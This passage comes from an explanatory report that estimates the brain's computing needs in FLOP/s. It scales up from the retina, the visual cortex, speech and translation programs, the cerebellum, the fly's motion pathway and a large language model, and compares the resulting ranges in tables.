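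Chichilnisky gave Open Philanthropy a reason to expect less than the extreme case. Making a circuit adaptable, whether biological or electronic, takes a lot of resources and makes the circuit more likely to malfunction. He therefore expects circuits to have evolved to be highly adaptable only where that gave the animal an advantage. His designs for artificial retinas assume less adaptability in the retina and the brain than competing designs do.

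Some critics suspect that neurons compute in ways the retina doesn't reveal. Paul Hughes, another contributor to the 1998 commentary, asked why Moravec ignored microtubules, the protein tubes that help give a cell its shape. If they were vital to the brain's computing, Hughes wrote, Moravec would have to raise his estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that an estimate based on the whole retina already covers every mechanism that matters there. The physicist Włodzisław Duch added that microtubules exist in all complex cells, and saw no evidence that they compute anything. Nobody in the exchange gave a reason to think that microtubules contribute more to computing outside the retina than in it.

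Meister told Open Philanthropy that protein circuits inside the brain's neurons could in theory perform complex chemical computations that models of the retina don't need. But he would add them to a model only if the evidence required it.

### Why it might need less

Moravec thought he might have overestimated the brain's computing power because evolution may have packed more computation into each cubic millimetre of retina than into ordinary brain tissue. His main reason was that sight matters so much to survival. The retina also has to be thin enough for light to pass through it.

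In the same reply he also gave an argument for the opposite conclusion. Evolution is less constrained in tissue that doesn't have to be transparent, so it may have found better designs there. Sandberg had made a similar point about shape. The retina has to be a flat sheet, which puts its cells further apart, whereas the cortex appears to be a dense three-dimensional network that could have significantly more computing power. These arguments are all plausible, but none of them estimates how large the difference would be.

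Redundancy is a stronger reason to expect a low value. Meister, for example, thinks the brain uses many noisy neurons for a single variable. The retina's output probably has less of this duplication, because a million fibres have to carry everything the eye sends to the brain. If a circuit in the cortex used 100 neurons for each variable and the retina used one, a program that replaced the cortical circuit could save far more computation than one that replaced the retina.

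Meister also thinks that some of the brain's methods may be terribly inefficient, and he expects human-level AI systems to use methods better suited to silicon. In his view, these systems would need less computing power than the amount estimated by scaling up from the retina.

### What the retina specialists expect

Carlsmith describes the retina experts he consulted as fairly sympathetic to scaling up, but they endorsed somewhat different things. Meister would be sympathetic to using the retina to set an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the whole brain, though he hadn't done the calculation himself. He thought it was roughly right to multiply the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes reach them, which is the mechanistic method.

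Chichilnisky calls the retina "a very reasonable null hypothesis" for what researchers will need to understand about the brain. He says that researchers tend to find in the brain what they found in the retina 20 to 40 years earlier. For example, retina researchers realised a couple of decades ago that different types of cell perform distinct computations, while cortex researchers recognised the importance of cell types much more recently. He admits that his specialty biases him towards this view. His claim is about how detailed a model has to be, which doesn't determine how much computing power a cubic centimetre of tissue needs. He also says that the retinal data needed to settle the level of detail aren't available yet.

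Baccus said "maybe" when asked whether cortical neurons would take about as much computing to model as retinal neurons. He was the only one of the three to suggest that a comparison by volume might work. He thinks the cortex probably performs many of the same kinds of computation as the retina, such as adjusting to changes in its inputs and representing them efficiently. Neuroscientists have found that several things they had attributed to the cortex happen first in the retina. Baccus also mentioned evidence from the Allen Institute that both tissues have few cell types for input and more for output.

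The size of the human genome is a further reason to expect the brain to be fairly uniform. Moravec notes that the genome contains only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one. He infers that the brain consists largely of regular structures that learning then refines. If so, it is less likely to contain thousands of unrelated circuits, each with its own computing density. But regular structures can still need far more or far less computing per cubic centimetre than the retina, which mostly lacks this refinement by learning.

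### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times as much.

Typing shows how the calculation works. A fast typist typing 120 words per minute, at five characters per word, presses ten keys per second. English text carries only about one bit per character, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A high-definition video stream takes about 5 million bits per second, according to Zimmer (2024) in the *New York Times*. Meister told Zimmer the finding was a counterweight to "endless hyperbole about how incredibly complex and powerful the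 human brain is".

Zheng and Meister distinguish an outer brain, which handles fast, detailed sensory and motor signals, from an inner brain, which works with the few bits needed to control behaviour. They find plausible explanations for the large number of neurons in the outer brain, but not for the number in the inner brain. If the inner brain handles so little information, perhaps its tissue needs much less computing than the retina's, which would put *k* far below 1.

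That conclusion doesn't follow from the bit rate alone. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ operations to choose one of 1,000 labels for a picture. A choice among 1,000 equally likely labels conveys about 10 bits, so a machine that labelled one picture per second would match the typist's rate while using about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The retina is also a counterexample, because a typist copying a page relies on it to produce those 10 bits per second, and even Moravec's computationally light program for the retina needs a billion operations per second.

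Part of the retina's work is handling an enormous input, which the inner brain doesn't have to do. But a task with little input and output can still take a great deal of computing, as factoring large numbers does. Meister may be right that typing is not such a task. It is less clear whether the same is true of tasks like finding a proof, where a person may think for weeks and then write down a few lines.

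*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026), a paper on brain implants, questions how much of the brain's work the figure covers, because the measure counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same. Someone solving a Rubik's cube may make only a few decisions per second, such as which face to turn next. Each turn also requires the solver to position the fingers, coordinate the muscles and correct the grip by touch, none of which adds to the bit rate. Some of that work happens in the spinal cord or in the mechanics of the hand and the cube, but the brain does much of the rest, and a machine would need to do it too to match a surgeon.

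Jiang largely accepts the figure of 10 bits per second as a measure of high-level choices, and uses it to argue that adding electrodes to implants won't speed up human communication indefinitely. But all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so a faster internal stream of plans or ideas remains possible. How fast it might be is an open empirical question.

According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025), the neuroscientist Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Anthony Zador was more enthusiastic, telling Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit, though nobody really knows why. Meister told the magazine that the gap would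 be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts at once, each at 10 bits per second. He said that why they can't is a deep mystery.

The finding makes it more plausible that large parts of the brain are redundant or do less computing than the retina for their size. But it doesn't give a value for *k*, because nobody knows how many operations the brain performs for each bit of behaviour.

### Which number moves the total most

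If the retina needs 10¹² FLOP/s, the brain is 5,000 times as large by volume, and *k* is 1, then the brain needs 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The table shows how this estimate changes when one of the three numbers changes and the other two stay the same. The range for *k* comes from the crude calculation with synapses.

| Number changed | Range | Brain (FLOP/s) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for the retina | 10⁹ to 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹⁷ | 100,000 |
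| *s*, by volume | 2,700 to 8,500 | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ to 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | about 3 |
| *k*, per cubic centimetre | 0.1 to 30 | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 300 |

Carlsmith's factors for *s* cover a much wider range, from 1,000 to a million, because they include scaling by neurons and by synapses. But switching from volume to synapses assumes that computing power scales more closely with the number of synapses than with volume, and the range for *k* already allows for that.

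The retina's own computing has by far the widest range, but much of this reflects the choice between detecting edges and motion and predicting spikes. If the model must predict spikes, the range narrows to 10¹²–10¹⁴, a factor of 100, and *k* becomes the larger source of uncertainty. Including learning would widen the range of *k* further, and by Carlsmith's figures could multiply its upper end by another hundred. Better models of the retina would narrow the range in the first row of the table, but the last row also depends on what the rest of the brain does.

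## Estimates from other parts of the brain

If the functional method is sound, starting from other parts of the brain should give roughly the same total as starting from the retina. But the retina is unusual because it is a separate piece of tissue that anatomists can weigh. For the rest of the brain, researchers usually start from a task that a program already does about as well as people. They work out how much computing the program needs and estimate what share of the brain does the same task:

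FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s for the program ÷ share of the brain

If a program that needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s replaces 1 per cent of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹² FLOP/s. The percentage should be a share of the brain's computing, but nobody can measure that, so estimators mostly use a share of its neurons. This assumes that every neuron does the same amount of computing.

### An image classifier and the visual cortex

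The visual cortex, at the back of the brain, processes signals from the eyes. At Dario Amodei's suggestion, Carlsmith compared it with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's top five guesses include the right label about 95 per cent of the time, and a person who took a similar test did about as well. The network uses about 10⁹ FLOP per photograph. People can recognise about ten images per second, so the network would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate.

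Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, and that its first stage, the primary visual cortex (V1), has 0.3 to 3 per cent. He then has to guess how much of this tissue's capacity goes into labelling images, and how much more computing a network would need to label them as well as a person can.

| Estimate | Tissue the network replaces | Share of the brain | Increase needed to reach human level | Brain (FLOP/s) |
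|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The increases allow for ways in which people still outperformed the networks of 2020. A tenfold increase roughly covers the difference in input, since the network takes in about 150,000 numbers while the optic nerve has a million fibres. A hundredfold increase would be enough for BiT-L, a larger network that copes better with unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith says he more or less made up the factor of 1,000.

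Even that factor may be too small. The performance of image-recognition networks fell by 40 to 45 per cent when researchers tested them on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs from real-world settings. People can also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing and, by one estimate, about 5,000 faces. Labelling a whole picture is one of the easier visual tasks. EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates several objects in a picture, uses about 300 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2.

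The share of the brain is the weakest part of the calculation. It varies by a factor of more than 300 across the table, and it may not have a true value, because no part of the visual cortex only labels images. In mice, the activity of V1 neurons that respond to pictures also reflects how the animal is moving, and their response to the same picture changes with where the mouse seems to be in a virtual maze. V1 also fills in gaps in a moving image, and its neurons keep learning, whereas a typical classifier does not.

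Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that any answer is right, even one as cautious as "at least a millionth".

He tried to base the share on recordings from monkeys. For about half the neurons in one study of V1, the image accounted for an average of 28 per cent of the variation in their activity, and networks trained to recognise objects could predict about half of that. Across all the neurons, this comes to 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7 per cent. Using 7 per cent of V1 and the hundredfold increase gives a total of about 5 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But a network that can predict 7 per cent of the variation in a tissue's activity does not necessarily do 7 per cent of its computation.

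Carlsmith is even less confident in these estimates than in his mechanistic ones. He still finds it informative that getting a total well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s requires the very pessimistic assumption that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the computing needed to replace 1 per cent of V1.

The classifier also provides a check on the retina estimates. At ten images per second, it uses half as much computing as the network that predicts spikes in a salamander's retina, even though its images have 20 times as many pixels and it identifies what is in them. The retina network runs ten times as often, so it uses less computing per image, but not much less. This suggests that predicting a tissue's spikes can take far more computing than performing a useful task on the same image.

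### Predicting activity in the cortex

Image classifiers process images somewhat like the visual cortex does, which makes them a more plausible substitute for it. Units in their early layers detect lines and edges, as V1 neurons do, and researchers can use the later layers to predict activity further along the visual pathway.

In 2014 Yamins and colleagues predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in neural responses in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition. In 2019 Cadena and colleagues reached 51.6 per cent in monkey V1 with a network trained to classify images, and 49.8 per cent with one trained directly on the recordings. Konrad Kording warned Carlsmith against overinterpreting such scores, because a trivial fact about a computer can account for half the variation in its transistors' activity.

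Predictions have since improved, though much more for mice than for monkeys. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) showed six mice tens of thousands of natural images while recording from 29,608 neurons in V1. Their network explained 73 per cent of the explainable variance, compared with 44 per cent in earlier work on a different set of recordings. They attributed the improvement mainly to better recordings and about six times as many training images. On Cadena's monkey recordings, where they could not add data, their network explained 56 per cent.

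More surprisingly, the network didn't need to be large. Two layers did about as well as four in both species. When Du and colleagues fitted a separate small model to each neuron, the models needed an average of 32 feature detectors in the second layer for mouse neurons and only seven for monkey neurons.

These scores are now similar to those for the retina, where the standard networks in the openretina package explain 45 to 71 per cent of the explainable variance. The comparison is rough, because Du and colleagues predicted responses to still images and the retina networks predicted responses to films. But it gives no evidence that V1 neurons are much harder to model than ganglion cells.

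The scores also leave out a lot of activity. Cadena and colleagues discarded 141 of their 307 monkey neurons because the images explained too little of their activity. In the rest, only about 28 per cent of the variation was explainable, so a model that captures 56 per cent of that captures about 16 per cent of the total. Some of the remainder is noise, which a machine could omit, but some may be work unrelated to the image. Such unrelated work is a bigger worry for mice than for monkeys, since Du and colleagues cite evidence that signals about the animal's behaviour do not appear in primate V1.

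In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) modelled several areas of the mouse visual cortex, using films instead of still images. They trained the core of their network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core and fitted only the remaining parts to each new mouse. Besides the film, the network takes the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed as input.

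With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the model's predictions reached a typical correlation of 0.65 with the recorded responses, after correcting for noise. Squaring this gives about 42 per cent of the variance. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of data. In a separate mouse, whose cortex researchers later mapped under an electron microscope, the correlations were between 0.58 and 0.76, or 34 to 58 per cent of the variance.

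The model could also predict responses to moving dots, noise patterns and other artificial stimuli, although Wang and colleagues had trained it only on natural films. For the neurons that most strongly preferred lines at a particular angle, it usually identified that angle to within about 4 degrees. It predicted responses in higher visual areas about as well as in V1, even though neurons in the higher areas respond to more complex features. Leaving out running speed and pupil size lowered its accuracy by only 2.8 per cent.

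The network could make accurate predictions without working like a mouse's brain. *Manifolds and Modules* (2025) studies Wang and colleagues' model as an experimental subject to see whether its parts have counterparts in the mouse visual system. For the functional method, this similarity matters less than the range of brain activity the model can predict. The mice watched films with their heads fixed, so the model has never had to reproduce what the visual cortex does when a mouse uses its eyes to find food or avoid a predator.

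### Speech, translation and sound

Eric Drexler used the same approach for language in his 2019 report. Deep Speech 2, a program that transcribes English and Mandarin about as accurately as people, needs roughly 10⁹ FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker. Drexler assumed that recognising speech takes more than 0.1 per cent of the brain's activity, so the whole brain would need less than 10¹² FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. If translation uses 1 per cent of the brain, the whole brain would need 10¹³ FLOP/s.

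Drexler based his shares on what he called immediate neural activity, an informal measure of how much of the brain's current activity could be helping with a task. This is more sensible than counting all the neurons in a region, since some of those neurons may be doing something else, but the shares are still a matter of judgment. If recognising speech took a thousandth of a per cent of the brain's activity, the same program would imply 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

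Translation also shows how hard it is to separate one task from the rest of what the brain does. A person who translates a joke has to understand why it is funny, which may draw on memories and social knowledge from outside any language area. A translation program that loses the joke does less of the task than the person, but it is unclear how much less.

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known estimates of this kind in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. One used software by Lloyd Watts, who had built working models of the parts of the brain that process sound. People locate a sound partly from the tiny difference in when it reaches each ear. Watts estimated that doing this as well as a person takes 10¹¹ calculations per second. Kurzweil put the tissue responsible at 0.1 per cent of the brain, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

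Kurzweil's other estimate came from a simulation of part of the cerebellum at the University of Texas. It represented about 10,000 neurons and needed about 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10,000 for each neuron. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

This is close to the mechanistic method, and it assumes that all the brain's neurons need as much computing as those in the cerebellum. About four fifths of them are in the cerebellum, but an estimate for those neurons gives little information about the much larger cells of the cortex. If each of the 16 billion cortical neurons needed 100 times as much computing as a cerebellar neuron, the total would be about 1.7 × 10¹⁶.

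In a later book, *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil proposed that the cortex consists of 300 million pattern recognisers, each a small group of neurons. He assumed 3,000 calculations per cycle for each recogniser and 100 cycles per second, which again gives about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. This agreement is weak support for his earlier figure, because both the number of recognisers and what each one does are his own hypotheses.

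Dettmers (2015), in *brain vs deep learning singularity*, objected that Kurzweil had relied on the neuroscience of 2005. He estimated that knowledge of the brain was doubling about every year, so researchers in 2005 had only about 0.1 per cent of the knowledge they had a decade later. He lists several later discoveries, including that the brain's connections can process information instead of acting as passive cables.

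The objection somewhat weakens the estimate from the cerebellum, which depends on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. It weakens the estimate from sound localisation much less, because a discovery about neurons could only show that the 0.1 per cent share was wrong.

### The fly's visual system

In the fruit fly, researchers can test how much of a tissue's activity follows from its wiring and a simple model of each neuron. For *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network from a map of the fly's motion-detecting pathways. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections, arranged in 721 repeating columns, each covering a small patch of the scene.

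In the model, almost every neuron is a single compartment whose voltage leaks away over time. The exception is a very large cell that spans the whole structure and is divided into one compartment per column. A neuron's output is proportional to how far its voltage exceeds a threshold.

The map shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is or how quickly the neurons respond. Because neurons of the same type have the same properties in the model, only 734 numbers were unknown. Lappalainen and colleagues set them by training the network to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neural activity. They repeated the training 50 times to see how much the results varied.

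They then compared the trained networks with the findings of 26 earlier studies. Biologists had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer. Together, the networks predicted this correctly for all 32, and the network that detected motion best was right for 30. The networks also identified the two families of cells, T4 and T5, known to respond selectively to the direction of motion.

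The networks needed both the right wiring and training on the task to predict the cells' responses well. With the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, they still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but predicted preferred directions of motion poorly. Networks that were trained but had only a rough map of which cell types connect to which did poorly overall. This may help explain why the wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* has not been enough to reproduce its behaviour. A wiring map leaves many values unknown, and researchers need to know what a circuit is for to find them by training.

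Even training on the task did not fully determine how the networks detected motion. Some of the trained networks contained T4 cells that preferred motion in the opposite direction to the fly's, yet their average error at detecting motion was only about 0.4 per cent higher. A machine that had to see motion could use either version, but a researcher trying to learn how the fly does it would need the one that matches the fly.

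Lappalainen and colleagues do not report an estimate for the human brain, but one can make a rough one. If a program updates every connection 100 times per second with one multiplication and one addition, the network needs:

1,513,231 × 2 × 100 ≈ 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s

That is about 6,600 FLOP/s per neuron, or 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. Flies react very quickly, so the model might have to be updated ten times as often, which would raise the total to 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Human neurons also have many more connections than the 33 per neuron in this model. A model with as many connections as human neurons have would need more computing unless it updated connections only when spikes arrived.

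A program written only to detect motion would need much less computing. It could use eight basic detectors with filters in each of the 721 columns, covering four directions for both light and dark edges. At 2,000 FLOP/s per detector, that comes to 721 × 8 × 2,000 ≈ 10⁷ FLOP/s. Copying the circuit neuron by neuron takes about 25 times as much computing, even with very simple model neurons.

The success of point neurons here is good evidence that they are adequate for this tissue, but weaker evidence that they are adequate for the human cortex. Many of the fly's visual neurons are small and do not spike, so treating each as a single compartment is a better approximation than it would be for a pyramidal cell. The model leaves out electrical synapses and the chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave, and it covers only motion detection, one of several functions of the fly's visual system.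 This part of the fly's brain is also a sensory system, like most of the tissues that simple models have reproduced, and Lappalainen and colleagues describe it as equivalent to the mammalian retina.

Some researchers are trying to infer a circuit's function from its wiring alone. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicts that six cell types in the same part of the fly detect the local orientation of shapes, a prediction that experiments can test. If such predictions prove reliable, researchers could identify functional units in tissue whose job is currently unknown, which the functional method most needs.

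### Language models

Large language models are an obvious unit to add, since they do many tasks that once required a human brain. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter the model uses.

Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters. According to the company, it uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token through a small selection of its subnetworks. A person reads about 250 words per minute, or roughly 5.5 tokens per second. At that speed, the model needs:

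2 × 32 billion × 5.5 ≈ 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s

This leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers also processes many tokens the reader never sees. If it produced 100 reasoning tokens for every answer token, answering at reading speed would take about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The total for the brain depends on the share of its work that the model replaced. If the model replaced all of it, 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s would be enough. If it replaced 1 per cent, the brain would need 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and if it replaced 0.1 per cent, 4 × 10¹⁴.

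There are reasonable arguments for both a large share and a small one. Answering a question about history, finding an error in a proof and writing a program all draw on memory and reasoning as well as the brain's language areas, so a model that matched a person at these tasks would be replacing work from much of the cortex. But it would not keep anyone's balance, guide a hand towards a cup or learn from a day's experience as a person does. It also stores facts in more languages than any person knows, so it isn't simply a part of a human brain. There is no way to turn these considerations into a percentage.

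Carlsmith's definition of a task removes the need to decide which part of the brain a model replaces. If a language model reviews a scientific paper as well and as quickly as a person does, the computing it uses is enough for that task. The result can't be scaled up to other tasks, though. It also covers only arithmetic, and the model needs enough memory for all of its trillion parameters even though it uses about 3 per cent of them at a time.

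### Comparing the estimates

This table compares the estimates for other parts of the brain with those from the retina. Each estimator multiplied the figure for one part by the scaling factor to get a figure for the whole brain.

| Unit | Standard of success | Operations per second | Scaling factor | Brain (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (Moravec, 1998) | Detect edges and motion | 10⁹ | 100,000 | 10¹⁴ |
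| Retina (Merkle) | Compare centre and surround | 10¹⁰ | 100 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Retina (spike-predicting networks) | Predict ganglion cells' spikes | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex (Carlsmith) | Label images as well as people | 10¹¹ to 10¹³ | 100 to 30,000 | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Speech recognition (Drexler) | Transcribe as accurately as people | 10⁹ | under 1,000 | under 10¹² |
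| Translation (Drexler) | Approach human quality | 10¹¹ | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Sound localisation (Kurzweil) | Locate sounds as well as people | 10¹¹ | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Part of the cerebellum (Kurzweil) | Simulate 10,000 neurons | 10⁸ | 10 million | 10¹⁵ |
| Fly motion pathway | Detect motion with the fly's own wiring | 3 × 10⁸ | 1.9 million | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Language model | Process text at reading speed | 4 × 10¹¹ | 1 to 1,000 | 4 × 10¹¹ to 4 × 10¹⁴ |

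The totals are compatible only very loosely, since they differ by more than eight orders of magnitude. Much of the difference comes from how success is defined. Estimates based on programs that only have to perform a task are mostly 10¹⁵ or less, while those based on networks that predict the retina's spikes are at least 10¹⁶.

The agreement among the lower totals is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the shares are round guesses such as 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and a guess ten times smaller would raise the total tenfold. The people who chose these shares also knew of earlier estimates, and may have found a share more plausible when it led to a total close to those estimates.

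Reversing the calculation removes the need to guess. If the brain's tasks require 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, spread evenly over its neurons, then a program that recognises speech using 10⁹ FLOP/s does the work of a millionth of the brain, or about 86,000 neurons. The image classifier would replace 860,000 neurons, compared with the hundreds of millions in V1 alone. If the brain's tasks require 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the speech program would replace only 860 neurons.

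It is hard to believe that 860 neurons could transcribe speech. Either the brain uses its neurons for this task far less efficiently than a program uses its operations, or 10¹⁷ is more than the brain's tasks require. Both possibilities suggest that a machine could do the brain's tasks with less computing. But engineers may have succeeded first at the tasks that need the least computing, in which case transcribing speech and labeling images would be a poor guide to how much computing the brain's other tasks need.

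An estimate based on a program that did everything an animal does would avoid the guess about shares and this bias towards easy tasks. Carlsmith mentions a virtual rodent that Merel and colleagues trained in 2020 to run and right itself in a simulated world, though it falls far short of a real one. Lappalainen and colleagues think that wiring maps of the fly's brain, combined with detailed models of its body, now make it possible to consider simulating a whole fly. An estimate from a whole animal would still have to be scaled up to a human brain, but anatomists can at least count the neurons in both brains.
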